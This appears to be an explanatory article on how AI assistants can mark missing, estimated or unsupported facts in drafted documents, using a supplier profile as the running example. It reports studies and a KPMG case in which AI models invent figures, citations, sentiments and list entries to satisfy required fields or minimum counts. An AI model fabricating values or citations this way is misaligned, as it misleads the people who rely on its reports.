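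Even with first-person hedges, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers, and people without AI did at least as well overall. The experiment also used AI answers from 2023 and yes-or-no questions rather than documents, and no one appears to have repeated it directly since. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence, from 489,283 real exchanges with chatbots. Users were more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, and to dispute the answer, when its wording was uncertain. The link with asking was slightly stronger. The study was observational, so the hedges may not have caused these reactions, and it couldn't show whether users checked anything outside the chat. Other kinds of flag can backfire. When Villavicencio and colleagues marked uncertainty on individual words, people agreed with the AI more.

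First-person hedges can also mislead readers of a document. In a chat, "I'm not sure" clearly refers to the assistant, but in a profile that the buyer circulates, "I" would seem to mean the buyer. "AI estimate" still makes sense after the buyer shares the profile, although Kim and colleagues did not test that wording.

### Gaps that leave no trace

Some users would rather have no mark at all. *Remove blank prompts*, a help page from PatientNotes, whose AI drafts clinical notes, gives users an instruction to add to their prompts to get rid of entries such as "not assessed". The first part sensibly tells the AI to use only the transcript and other supplied notes. The second tells it to "leave that section blank instead of noting its absence" when information is missing.

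Suppose a patient has stomach pain and the note has nothing under "abdomen". The next doctor can't tell whether the first one examined the abdomen and found nothing unusual, examined it without saying so aloud, or didn't examine it, and may wrongly assume that someone has ruled out a problem. "Not assessed" would warn against that, but it can overstate what the AI knows, because the AI only has a record of what people said. "Not mentioned in the consultation" is more accurate. The vendor's customers are right that a page of "not assessed" entries is tedious to read. A single line at the end, such as "Not mentioned: abdomen, reflexes", would solve most of that problem without hiding the gaps.

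Later readers already have reason to be wary of AI-written consultation notes. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial AI products wrote from 142 consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure, and that two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

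Unmarked gaps also cause trouble when another AI system reads the document. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models a text and a copy with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly, but the best model scored 71.2 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed lines and false reports. The researchers then put a placeholder in each gap and retested three of the models:

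| Model | Unmarked gap | Ten underscores | The words "missing line" in angle brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |

On average, marking the gaps raised scores by 35.7% relative to leaving them unmarked. Fu and colleagues suspect that marking helps because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, can't act on a gap that contains no text. Words helped all three models more than underscores did, which modestly supports using words instead of a blank line, though the study didn't test placeholders that name the missing fact.

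It is unclear whether newer models still need this help. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranks models from 2025 at the top. Two studies from 2026 suggest that noticing absences remains difficult in related tasks. One of them, *MissingBench-Verified*, tested nine recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pictures with an essential part removed. On average, the models recognised that the part wasn't visible 50.6% of the time, compared with 97.6% for people.

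In the other study, which used text, Fox and colleagues had AI judges score clinical notes against transcripts, then compared the scores of flawed notes with those of corrected versions. Eight judge designs ranked the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered detail, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. These judges ran without step-by-step reasoning, which may have held them back. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note worked better, but even the more sensitive version of this method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. As Fox and colleagues point out, a checker can't insert placeholders because it can't locate the missing facts. The assistant that writes the document is much better placed to insert them, because it has just looked for the fact and failed to find it.

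### How marks fail

People sometimes publish placeholders by accident. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, an advice page for editors, lists examples such as "[Your Name]", the date "2025-XX-XX" and the web link "INSERT_SOURCE_URL_30". A search for square brackets would find the name but miss the date and the link, so it is important for an assistant to use the same format for every placeholder.

A leftover placeholder is embarrassing, and in a contract a missing deadline could do real harm. But anyone can find a placeholder with a search, and a reader who comes across one knows that the fact is missing. Hexley's invented revenue of "£4.2 million" looks just like a real figure, so the buyer would have to check every figure in the profile to find it.

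Example values are risky because readers can mistake them for real ones. In one example from Wikipedia, an AI-written passage about computers in brain-injury rehabilitation cited record number 3 in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The tool had probably used the number 3 because this was its third source, but record 3 is a 1975 biochemistry paper. Since the link worked, a Wikipedia editor turned it into a full reference without noticing the mismatch. An assistant should therefore show the format of a founding year as "YYYY" rather than "1990".

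Hedging everything makes an assistant look incompetent and makes the meaning of each hedge less clear. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people played a trivia game with two AI agents. They saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", and decided whether to rely on it. One agent mixed moderately sure phrases with very confident ones, and the other mixed them with doubtful ones. Participants rated the doubtful agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5 and the confident agent's at 3.35. Only 39.8% would work with the doubtful agent again, compared with 74% for the confident one. But they relied on the same moderate phrases about 5 percentage points more often when they came from the doubtful agent. So "I think" may start to look like a firm statement in a profile full of "possibly".

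Some hedges are unsupported. Wikipedia's page quotes a passage in which information about a mountain's wildlife "is limited in the provided search results", followed by a guess about what probably lives there. "Limited" may only mean that the search was poor. For Hexley, "not in the supplier's letter" is safe, but "Hexley does not publish its revenue" would be another invention.

Hedges can also disappear when someone edits or summarises the text. Fox and colleagues found examples of this "hardened uncertainty" in clinician-written notes from public research collections. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. An editor can turn "about 40 employees" into "40 employees" by deleting one word. The uncertainty in "between 25 and 60 employees" is harder to remove, because the editor would have to choose a number to make the figure look certain.

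### The supplier profile in prose

With these rules, the Hexley profile could read:

> **Hexley Castings Ltd: supplier profile (draft, 6 open items)**
>
> Hexley Castings Ltd supplies aluminium pump housings. Its registered office is at 12 Foundry Lane, Oxbury. The company dates from [YEAR FOUNDED - HEXLEY TO SUPPLY] and has between 25 and 60 employees [HEADCOUNT - AI ESTIMATE, NOT IN LETTER, HEXLEY TO CONFIRM]. Its 2025 revenue was [2025 REVENUE - HEXLEY TO SUPPLY].
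>
> In a letter of 3 March 2026, Hexley said it was working towards ISO 9001. It named Brackwater Pumps as a customer who would discuss its work. The other references are [CUSTOMER REFERENCE 2 - HEXLEY TO SUPPLY] and [CUSTOMER REFERENCE 3 - HEXLEY TO SUPPLY].
>
> The payment-risk rating is [PAYMENT-RISK RATING - FINANCE TO SUPPLY].
>
> **Still needed**
>
> - From Hexley: year founded, headcount (now an estimate), 2025 revenue, customer references 2 and 3
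> - From finance: payment-risk rating

Before sending the finished version to anyone else, the buyer can check it in a few minutes:

1. Search for "[", which should no longer appear anywhere. Then search for "XX", "INSERT" and "TK", in case the assistant used another form.
2. Go through the eight fields on the original form and find each one in the text. If the assistant dropped a field without a mark, there is nothing to search for.
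3. Go through the six open items in the draft and confirm that an answer from Hexley or the finance department has replaced each mark. If the headcount flag has gone but nobody has heard from Hexley, someone has simply deleted the warning.

This check won't catch a value that the assistant should have marked but didn't. If Hexley's profile still said "ISO 9001 certified", the buyer would have to compare the profile with the letter to find the mistake.

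## Citing a source and checking that it supports the value

The assistant can cite Hexley's letter for the four entries that come from it: the name, the address, the progress towards ISO 9001 and Brackwater Pumps. But a language model can make up a citation as easily as a headcount. A useful citation has to pass three tests: the source exists, it contains the value, and it supports the value as worded. A bad version of the profile could fail each of them:

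| Entry and citation | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Founded 1987 (Hexley Castings, *Annual Report 2024*) | The report may not exist. The assistant has only seen the letter. |
| 42 employees (Hexley's letter, 3 March 2026) | The letter exists but gives no headcount. |
| ISO 9001 certified (Hexley's letter, 3 March 2026) | The letter mentions ISO 9001, but only as something Hexley is "working towards". |

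A program can look up a report in a catalogue or search the letter for "42". The certification error is harder to catch because someone has to read the sentence and compare its meaning with the entry.

A source can also support a different claim from the one in the field. Suppose the assistant estimates Hexley's headcount and cites an industry survey, which found that most small foundries have between 25 and 60 employees. The survey describes foundries in general and may not have included Hexley. The assistant can cite it as the basis for the estimate, as long as it keeps the flag.

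### What citations do to trust

If the assistant writes "£4.2 million" without a source, the buyer may ask where the figure came from. If "(Hexley Castings, *Annual Report 2025*)" follows it, she already has an answer, and somebody appears to have checked the figure. A citation can therefore make an unsupported value look more finished than it would without one.

Under the cost rule, stating the £4.2 million figure without a flag wasted 206 minutes on average, because the buyer noticed only 30% of wrong values. If a false citation halved that share to 15%, the average loss would rise to 250 minutes. The 15% is invented, but experiments give some idea of how citations affect readers.

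In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were at most three sentences long. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw links to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw random links taken from other people's questions.

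Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first increase was significant, but the second was not. In a regression that controlled for participants' backgrounds, a citation added 0.39 points, less 0.27 if it was random. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but these figures leave a rise of only about 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. The stronger finding is that participants rarely checked where citations led. They could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations.

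The system wrote each answer first and then put it into a search engine to find pages to cite, so even the relevant links were not the chatbot's sources. Those pages may well support the answers, but the experiment didn't test whether they did.

A larger experiment found less effect. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Answers with source icons were not rated significantly higher for trust or accuracy than answers with no indicator. Participants saw only one answer each and couldn't open the sources, so the result may not carry over to a live chatbot. They were also poor at judging the answers unaided. Incorrect answers, one of which recommended watering a snake plant every day, scored 3.63 on a five-point accuracy scale, compared with 3.78 for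 correct answers.

In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they checked AI answers some of the time, which could mean they checked very few. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy without making participants feel they had to check them. When participants checked facts, they often went to the same sources as Copilot, which would not expose an error in the source.

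Citations can help people who check them. Kim, Liao and others followed their study of hedges with a 2025 experiment on sources and explanations. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, people who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still relied on it too much. A 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reports that citations in that experiment were associated with less overreliance.

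In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park tried to separate the effect of seeing a citation from the effect of reading the source. Six people answered quiz questions with help from a chatbot, whose answers had either a matching citation or a clearly unrelated one. When the answers had no hedge, participants accepted 63% of those with matching citations and 60% of those with unrelated ones. Among the answers whose source they opened, they accepted 58% of those with matching citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones. Adding "I'm not sure" raised the share of sources they opened from 30% to 70%.

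This pilot is too small to settle much, and its averages are hard to reconcile. Taken at face value, they imply that when participants didn't open a source, they accepted nearly every unrelated citation but only about six in ten matching ones, even though they couldn't tell the two kinds apart without opening the source.

Where a citation leads also seems to matter. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind a claim about data. Readers rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than they did with no explanation. Showing the program code instead was less effective for incorrect claims, presumably because the code was harder to read. For Hexley, this favours putting the relevant words from the letter beside the entry.

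Some developers still treat a rise in trust as a success in itself. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes an assistant that fills in application forms and cites the part of the student's profile it used for each answer. In preliminary results, 89% of evaluators said the citations increased their trust. Higher trust is good if the citations were right, but a trust rating doesn't measure that.

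### The KPMG report on agentic AI

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. Agentic AI means systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The report included short case studies of companies around the world, with 45 citations. KPMG removed the report from its websites in 2026, after GPTZero examined the citations. GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-written text and faulty citations.

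According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only 5 of the 45 citations accurately pointed to a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to real sources but had altered or invented details, most often the title. The other 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also rated whether each traceable source supported the case study that cited it. Putting its two sets of ratings together gives:

| State of the reference | Citations | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
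|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered or partly invented | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
| Too vague to trace | 12 | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |

A correct reference did not show that the claim was correct. One of the five accurate references was to a magazine article about how the Swiss bank UBS used a Microsoft AI platform. KPMG cited it for the claim that UBS used AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance. GPTZero found no description of agents in the article, and UBS called the claims "factually incorrect".

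Other sources failed for different reasons. A 2019 press release appeared to be the source for a claim that the railway company JR East used AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption, but it doesn't mention AI. The article cited for the Dutch telecoms company KPN uses "agents" to refer to human staff, so someone who only searched for the word would have accepted the citation.

Conversely, 11 of the faulty references led to sources that did support the claim. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made a similar point when they faced reports of faulty references in their papers. Fortune (2026) quotes them as saying that even if 1.1% of the papers had incorrect references because of AI, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". This defence works if an author read the right paper and asked a model only to format the reference, but a reader who can't find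 the source can't tell whether the author read it.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, and its standard for references is strict: it counts a paraphrased title as a fault. Some of its support ratings are also debatable. It rated one source as only "partial support" because the source was of poor quality, and failed another because the footnote seemed to be two paragraphs late. The main finding doesn't depend on those cases. In the Financial Times' *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* (2026), Swiss Federal Railways called KPMG's claim about it "not accurate", and Transport for London called the claim about its services "misleading". NHS Greater Manchester said the claim that it used agents to triage patients and predict readmissions "doesn't really align" with the apparent source, a press release about a tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

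GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI in each country, and that the tool supplied them whether or not its sources contained any. KPMG has not confirmed this, but it told the Financial Times that it was investigating and that its guidelines require staff to validate content and verify sources.

By then, trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had repeated some of the report's findings, and GPTZero found chatbots citing it too. Anyone who cited KPMG for the UBS claim would have passed all three tests, because the report existed, contained the claim and supported it as worded. The tests don't check whether the source is correct, so for an important field the assistant should look for the original source. Hexley's letter is good enough evidence that the company says it is working towards ISO 9001, but once Hexley says it has the certificate,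 the buyer should ask to see it.

### Matching quotes automatically

Software can do part of the checking if the assistant quotes its source word for word. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built such a system for people who write about climate change. It works from a fixed collection of 162 documents:

1. The system finds passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with word-for-word quotes and citations.
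2. A program strips formatting and punctuation from each quote and from the source, so that a stray comma doesn't spoil a match.
3. It looks for an exact match. If it finds one, the quote scores 1.
4. If not, it looks for a fuzzy match, meaning a passage that shares many of the words but leaves some out or rephrases them. This scores between 0.4 and 1.
5. If that fails too, it looks for at least three isolated keywords. A keyword match scores below 0.4.
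6. The screen underlines the quote in green for a score of at least 0.8, yellow for 0.4 to 0.8 and red for anything lower. Clicking on the quote opens the source at the matching passage.

Every exact match is therefore green, but inexact matches can be green too. A long quote missing only the word "not" might still score above 0.8.

Xu and colleagues tested the system on 26 professional storytellers, including journalists, film-makers and game designers. Each spent 20 minutes developing story ideas with the coloured underlines and 20 minutes with a version that had only numbered citations and plain quotes. The averages per person were:

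| Measure | Numbered citations only | With coloured underlines | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations or underlined quotes | 3.46 | 21.35 | Yes |
| Sources opened | 1.77 | 2.58 | No |
| Sources opened for under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | Yes |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.58 | 5.11 | Yes |
| Ease of verification, out of 7 | 5.19 | 5.38 | No |

Hovers rose sixfold in the coloured version, but it also gave people far more to hover over. Of its 555 hovers, 525 were on the underlined quotes, which did nothing in the other version. The remaining 30 were on the numbered citations, or about 1.2 per person, compared with 3.5 in the other version. Some of the hovers may have been the mouse crossing the text. Still, the colours did direct attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both low-scoring and high-scoring quotes, the low-scoring ones got an average of 3.24 hovers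 each and the high-scoring ones 0.86.

The warnings were mostly right. The model produced 1,340 quotes, of which 84 had medium or low scores. Xu and colleagues checked these 84 by hand and found that 79 were wrong: 37 were fabricated, 36 were misattributed and 6 were paraphrases presented as quotes. They didn't check the other 1,256, so the number of errors among the quotes underlined in green is unknown. They also didn't measure whether participants noticed the errors, so it isn't clear whether the extra trust was justified.

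Quote matching would catch an invented quote from Hexley's letter, such as "we employ 42 people", but not the entry "ISO 9001 certified" backed by the real quote "working towards ISO 9001". Because that quote is exact, the underline would be green, and the buyer might trust the wrong entry more. Quote matching would also miss a real quote that leaves out a following sentence that changes its meaning, or one from an outdated document. Two of the storytellers complained of outdated or incorrect material in the answers, which matching quotes to the source would not fix.

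The method also helps little when there is nothing to quote. Revenue per employee, for example, is calculated from two figures, so the assistant should show and cite both. Other ways of highlighting doubtful text use the model's own uncertainty instead of a match with a source.

The buyer can ask a second AI model whether the quoted passage supports the exact wording of the entry. That could catch the certification error, but the second model can misread the passage too, so she should read it herself for any field where an error would be expensive.

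### How often citations fail

Published failure rates vary widely because they count different things. In the storyteller study, conducted in October and November 2025, at least 5.9% of the quotes were wrong. The conditions were favourable, with a small set of documents and an instruction to quote word for word, and the figure excludes accurate quotes attached to the wrong claim. Sohn and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that about 25% of ChatGPT's citations do not support its answer. Of the 33 traceable citations in the KPMG report, 14 (42%) did not support the claim and 7 supported it only partly. GPTZero was investigating a report with obvious faults, so these figures show how bad a published document can get rather than what is typical.

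None of these figures describes the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. But even with a low failure rate, a document with several citations can have a substantial chance of containing a bad one. If 6% of citations fail independently, a profile with four citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad one. At 25%, the chance is 68%. A purchasing department that uses an assistant regularly could measure its own failure rate by checking a sample of citations by hand.

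### Citing only what the assistant has opened

An assistant should cite a source only if it has opened it and found the supporting passage during the task. Otherwise, it should flag the value or leave a placeholder. It shouldn't rely on a title generated from memory, which may be made up, or on a search result snippet, which may omit words that change the meaning.

The order of work matters too. An assistant that writes "1987" first and then searches for a page to cite is likely to settle for anything that mentions Hexley and 1987. It should instead start from the source:

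1. Open the source and find the passage.
2. Copy the shortest part that supports the value without losing a qualification such as "working towards".
3. Write the entry so that it claims no more than the passage does. Check whom it is about, what date it applies to and how certain it is.
4. Put the quote and its location next to the entry.

For Hexley, this produces four citations, all to the letter of 3 March 2026:

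| Entry | Words in the letter |
|---|---|
| Hexley Castings Ltd | "Hexley Castings Ltd" (letterhead) |
| 12 Foundry Lane, Oxbury | "Registered office: 12 Foundry Lane, Oxbury" |
| Working towards ISO 9001 | "working towards ISO 9001" |
| Customer reference: Brackwater Pumps | "would be glad to tell you about our work" |

The last quote doesn't name the customer, so the assistant should extend it back to "Brackwater Pumps". Otherwise, the buyer will have to find the rest of the sentence herself.

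The headcount keeps its flag and gets no citation. The placeholders get no citation either, but they can include a place to look, as in "[YEAR FOUNDED - CHECK COMPANY REGISTER]". The wording has to make clear that nobody has looked there yet. "1987 (company register)" would be a false citation even if the register listed that year, because the assistant never opened the register.

Software can enforce part of the rule. The system that runs the assistant can record which files and web pages the assistant opened, and a program can reject citations to anything else. This would have stopped the assistant from citing the invented annual report. It wouldn't stop the assistant from citing the letter for a headcount that isn't in it, so the program should also require a quote and check that the quote appears in the source.

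The rule will leave more gaps, which some users will dislike. The storytellers' system refused to answer questions that its documents didn't cover. One participant called its "not enough information" replies "hard stops" and expected a partial answer instead. Xu and colleagues suggest giving partial answers that state what is missing, as the Hexley profile does.

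## Forms and structured data: letting a field say "unknown"

A profile written in prose can include a bracketed placeholder wherever a fact is missing, but software that loads suppliers into a database often can't accept one. For example, it may accept only a number under "revenue" and reject "[2025 REVENUE - HEXLEY TO SUPPLY]".

### How a schema restricts the answer

Programs often exchange such data as JSON, a text format that pairs each field's name with its value. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. A developer in the purchasing department might write this one for the supplier profile:

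```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "legal_name": {"type": "string"},
    "registered_address": {"type": "string"},
    "year_founded": {"type": "integer"},
    "employees": {"type": "integer"},
    "revenue_2025_gbp": {"type": "number"},
    "quality_certification": {"enum": ["certified", "not certified"]},
    "payment_risk": {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high"]},
    "customer_references": {
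      "type": "array",
      "items": {"type": "string"},
      "minItems": 3
    }
  },
  "required": ["legal_name", "registered_address", "year_founded",
               "employees", "revenue_2025_gbp", "quality_certification",
               "payment_risk", "customer_references"]
}
```

The last entry, "required", makes all eight fields compulsory. The "enum" keyword limits a field to a fixed list, so the payment-risk rating must be "low", "medium" or "high". The "minItems" keyword sets a minimum count, here three customer references.

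The schema can't be filled in honestly from Hexley's letter alone, though each rule looks sensible because the buyer does want a rating and three references. The founding year has to be a whole number, and the letter mentions only one customer. Even the certification field, which the letter does cover, has no option for "working towards".

The developer can paste the schema into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding, which lets the model emit only what the schema permits. Before each token, the decoding software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of those that remain.

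Suppose that, with no restrictions on its output, the model would fill in the payment-risk rating as "unknown" with a probability of 90%, "low" with 6%, "medium" with 3% and "high" with 1%. (The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.) The software removes "unknown", which raises "low" to 60%, "medium" to 30% and "high" to 10%. The database receives "low", and the record doesn't show that the model had given "unknown" a 90% probability.

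A compulsory field doesn't have to work this way. Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs* that when OpenAI launched its enforced mode in August 2024, every field had to be on the "required" list. But "required" only means that the field's name must appear. The developer can still permit null, JSON's word for "no value", or add "unknown" to a closed list. Such an entry is an escape value.

### The same question in three formats

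In July 2026 Usman published an experiment on how much the answer format matters. Thirteen models received the same inputs and question, and only the answer format changed. The main inputs were 40 invented social media posts with like and reply counts but no reply text. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Nobody could tell that from the counts, so any specific description was a fabrication.

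The three formats were:

- Prose of two to four sentences, in which the model could simply explain that it had no replies to go on.
- JSON with an escape value, in which every field also accepted "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- JSON with required fields and no escape value. It asked for a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

A program scored the JSON by looking for concrete values, and a language model judged the prose. The table gives the share of answers that contained a fabrication:

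| Model | Prose | JSON with escape value | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers. When filling in a field, it never invented one if the field had an escape value, and always did if the field had none. In one case, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never received.

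Every valid answer was false, but GPT-5.5 could still have avoided fabricating one by breaking the format, as two of the Claude models did. Haiku wrote a prose explanation instead of JSON in all 40 trials, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. This is honest, but a program that requires JSON treats prose as an error, so the developer may only see a crash. GPT-5.5 with the escape value was the only combination that produced neither fabrications nor format errors.

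Usman concludes that the form causes hallucination. The evidence is strong for GPT-5.5 but weaker for most of the other models, which fabricated so often in prose that a required field could add little. Sonnet fabricated slightly less in JSON. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest and largest Claude models resisted filling required fields with fabrications and the middle one didn't. Usman attributes the differences to training, which is plausible, though the experiment couldn't examine how any company had trained its models.

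### Closed lists, free text and instructions

A second set of inputs shows which kinds of field cause the trouble. Usman gave GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models 20 support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but with a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. With required fields, every GPT-5.5 answer again contained a fabrication, but not in every field:

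| Field | Type | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum count | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in the free-text field, but the closed list had no such entry, so it inferred that the customer was "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. The payment-risk rating is therefore the most worrying field in the Hexley schema. The founding year and revenue fields have the same weakness, because a numeric field has no room for a comment.

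None of the Claude models fabricated anything about the customers in any format. Sonnet, which had invented the reactions of a crowd in 90% of trials, refused all 20 times to fill in the required fields for an untranscribed call. A developer who had tested Sonnet only on support tickets would not have seen how it behaves on social media posts. All four models completed every field correctly when they had the transcript, so they weren't refusing to fill in forms in general.

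Usman tested whether an instruction could solve the problem, telling six models not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. This had cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4, another open model, went from 100% fabrication to 0% by returning null everywhere, and Opus continued to avoid fabricating. The test had only ten trials per model, so it could have missed a modest effect, but the instruction clearly can't be relied on. A company that moves an assistant from prose to JSON should test its safeguards again.

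The escape value was an easy fix for GPT-5.5 and mostly worked for Opus. Seven of the nine open models used it in 2% of trials or fewer. Gemma 4 26B used it in 40%, so the claim in the paper's abstract that all nine ignored it is too strong.

To rule out models simply not following the schema, Usman repeated the test on five open models with constrained decoding. In 203 trials, they never used the escape value for sentiment, themes or the quote, though they used it 12 times for the level of controversy. A typical one of those 12 answers called the reaction positive, listed three themes, made up a quote and then gave "insufficient_evidence" for controversy. The models could evidently produce the escape value, but the experiment doesn't explain why they so rarely used it where it mattered.

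The test used only two kinds of input, both artificial and in English, and the closed models ran inside coding tools that may add hidden instructions. Nobody appears to have rerun the test on newer closed models, so the 100% for GPT-5.5 may not hold for its successors. A study of minimum counts provides newer evidence on open models.

### Minimum counts and padded lists

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, studied what models do when a schema requires more items than a document contains. They used 558 real documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports, each with a checked list of the items it contained. Eight open models had to list, for example, all the requests in an email, using a schema that required at least three or five items.

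Qwen3.5-9B was given an email with one request and a schema that specified three. It returned the request, a sentence that contained no request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

The next table covers documents with fewer items than the stated number. A list counts as padded if it has more entries, not counting repeats and placeholders such as "N/A", than the document has items. The last column gives the share of real items that the models missed.

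| What the model was given | Padded lists | Real items missed |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| A maximum in the schema | 35.7% | 20.9% |
| "Up to" the number, in the instruction | 42.7% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly" the number, in the instruction | 50.9% | 21.6% |
| A minimum in the schema, not enforced | 55.4% | 18.2% |
| The same minimum, plus a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 24.3% |
| An enforced minimum | 90.1% | 8.6% |
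| An enforced minimum, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 13.6% |

Even without a number, the models padded about a third of their lists through ordinary extraction error. To separate this from the effect of the minimum, Barali and Paudel looked at the documents each model had got exactly right without a minimum. The models padded 35.2% of these lists when given a minimum and 5.0% when given a maximum. On documents that already held enough items, the minimum didn't lengthen the lists. Both results suggest that models pad to reach the minimum.

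Most of the padding was real text from the document. For a receipt with one item, Qwen3.5-9B added "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". When the minimum was not enforced, about 63% of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, and 47% of all extra entries appeared word for word in the source. Quote matching can catch an invented customer for Hexley, but it would miss about half of this padding. If the assistant filled the three reference slots with "Brackwater Pumps", "Ms Arden" and "J. Pell", every name would be in the letter, but Ms Arden is its recipient and J. Pell works in Hexley's sales department.

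Retries increased padding. Some software checks a reply against the schema and, if the list is too short, sends it back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once for each short reply. With Qwen3.5-9B, 10.0% of those replies had padded lists before the retry and 69.0% had them afterwards. Kimi K3's share went up from 14.0% to 78.3%. Some replies were already padded before the retry because a list of two can be too short for the schema and still too long for a document with one item. Often, though, the first reply was correct, and the model padded it only after the automatic check rejected it.

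When a minimum length was set, letting Qwen3.5-9B reason first raised the share of lists it padded from 43–47% to 81–83%. A search of its reasoning found that it had usually mentioned the shortage before padding the list.

Barali and Paudel decided before the main study that the instruction to list all the requests should take priority over the schema, because a developer writes a schema before seeing any particular document. Their choice seems right for the buyer, who would rather have one real reference than three entries, two of them useless. But since the schema did ask for three items, the models' behaviour is easier to understand as following instructions than as failing to read the document.

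The study didn't test closed models, which may pad less. GPT-5.5 invented complaints to meet a minimum in only 3 of 20 tickets. But the effect isn't limited to small or old models. The minimum also lengthened the lists from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by more than one entry on average.

Only 0.3% of the 9,542 real schemas that Barali and Paudel examined required two or more entries in a list of text entries or records, while 7.7% required at least one. Even a minimum of one can do harm. When documents had nothing to list, the models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time without a minimum and 82.4% of the time with an enforced minimum of one. Allowing "N/A" lowered the rate to 30.0%.

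### Codes for missing and provisional data

People who exchange data for a living have long needed to mark gaps and doubtful values, and they have standard codes for it. Statistical agencies use SDMX, a standard for sharing official statistics. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) provides a letter to accompany each figure. These are the most relevant ones:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
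| A | Normal value |
| P | Provisional: the agency used its standard method but expects to revise the figure |
| E | Estimated by the agency that sent the data |
| I | Imputed by the agency that received the data, to fill a gap |
| V | Unvalidated: as received, with no further check of quality |
| U | Low reliability |
| O | Missing, with no reason given |
| M | Missing because the data cannot exist |
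| L | Missing because nobody collected the data, though they exist |
| Q | Suppressed, for example to protect confidentiality |

The distinction between E and I is useful for AI output because someone who later finds a figure in a database should be able to tell the two apart. If Hexley estimated its own headcount, that would be an E. The assistant's figure of 25 to 60 employees is closer to an I, because the buyer's side produced it to fill a gap in what Hexley had sent. Neither is a P, which implies that an agency has done its usual work and has a first result.

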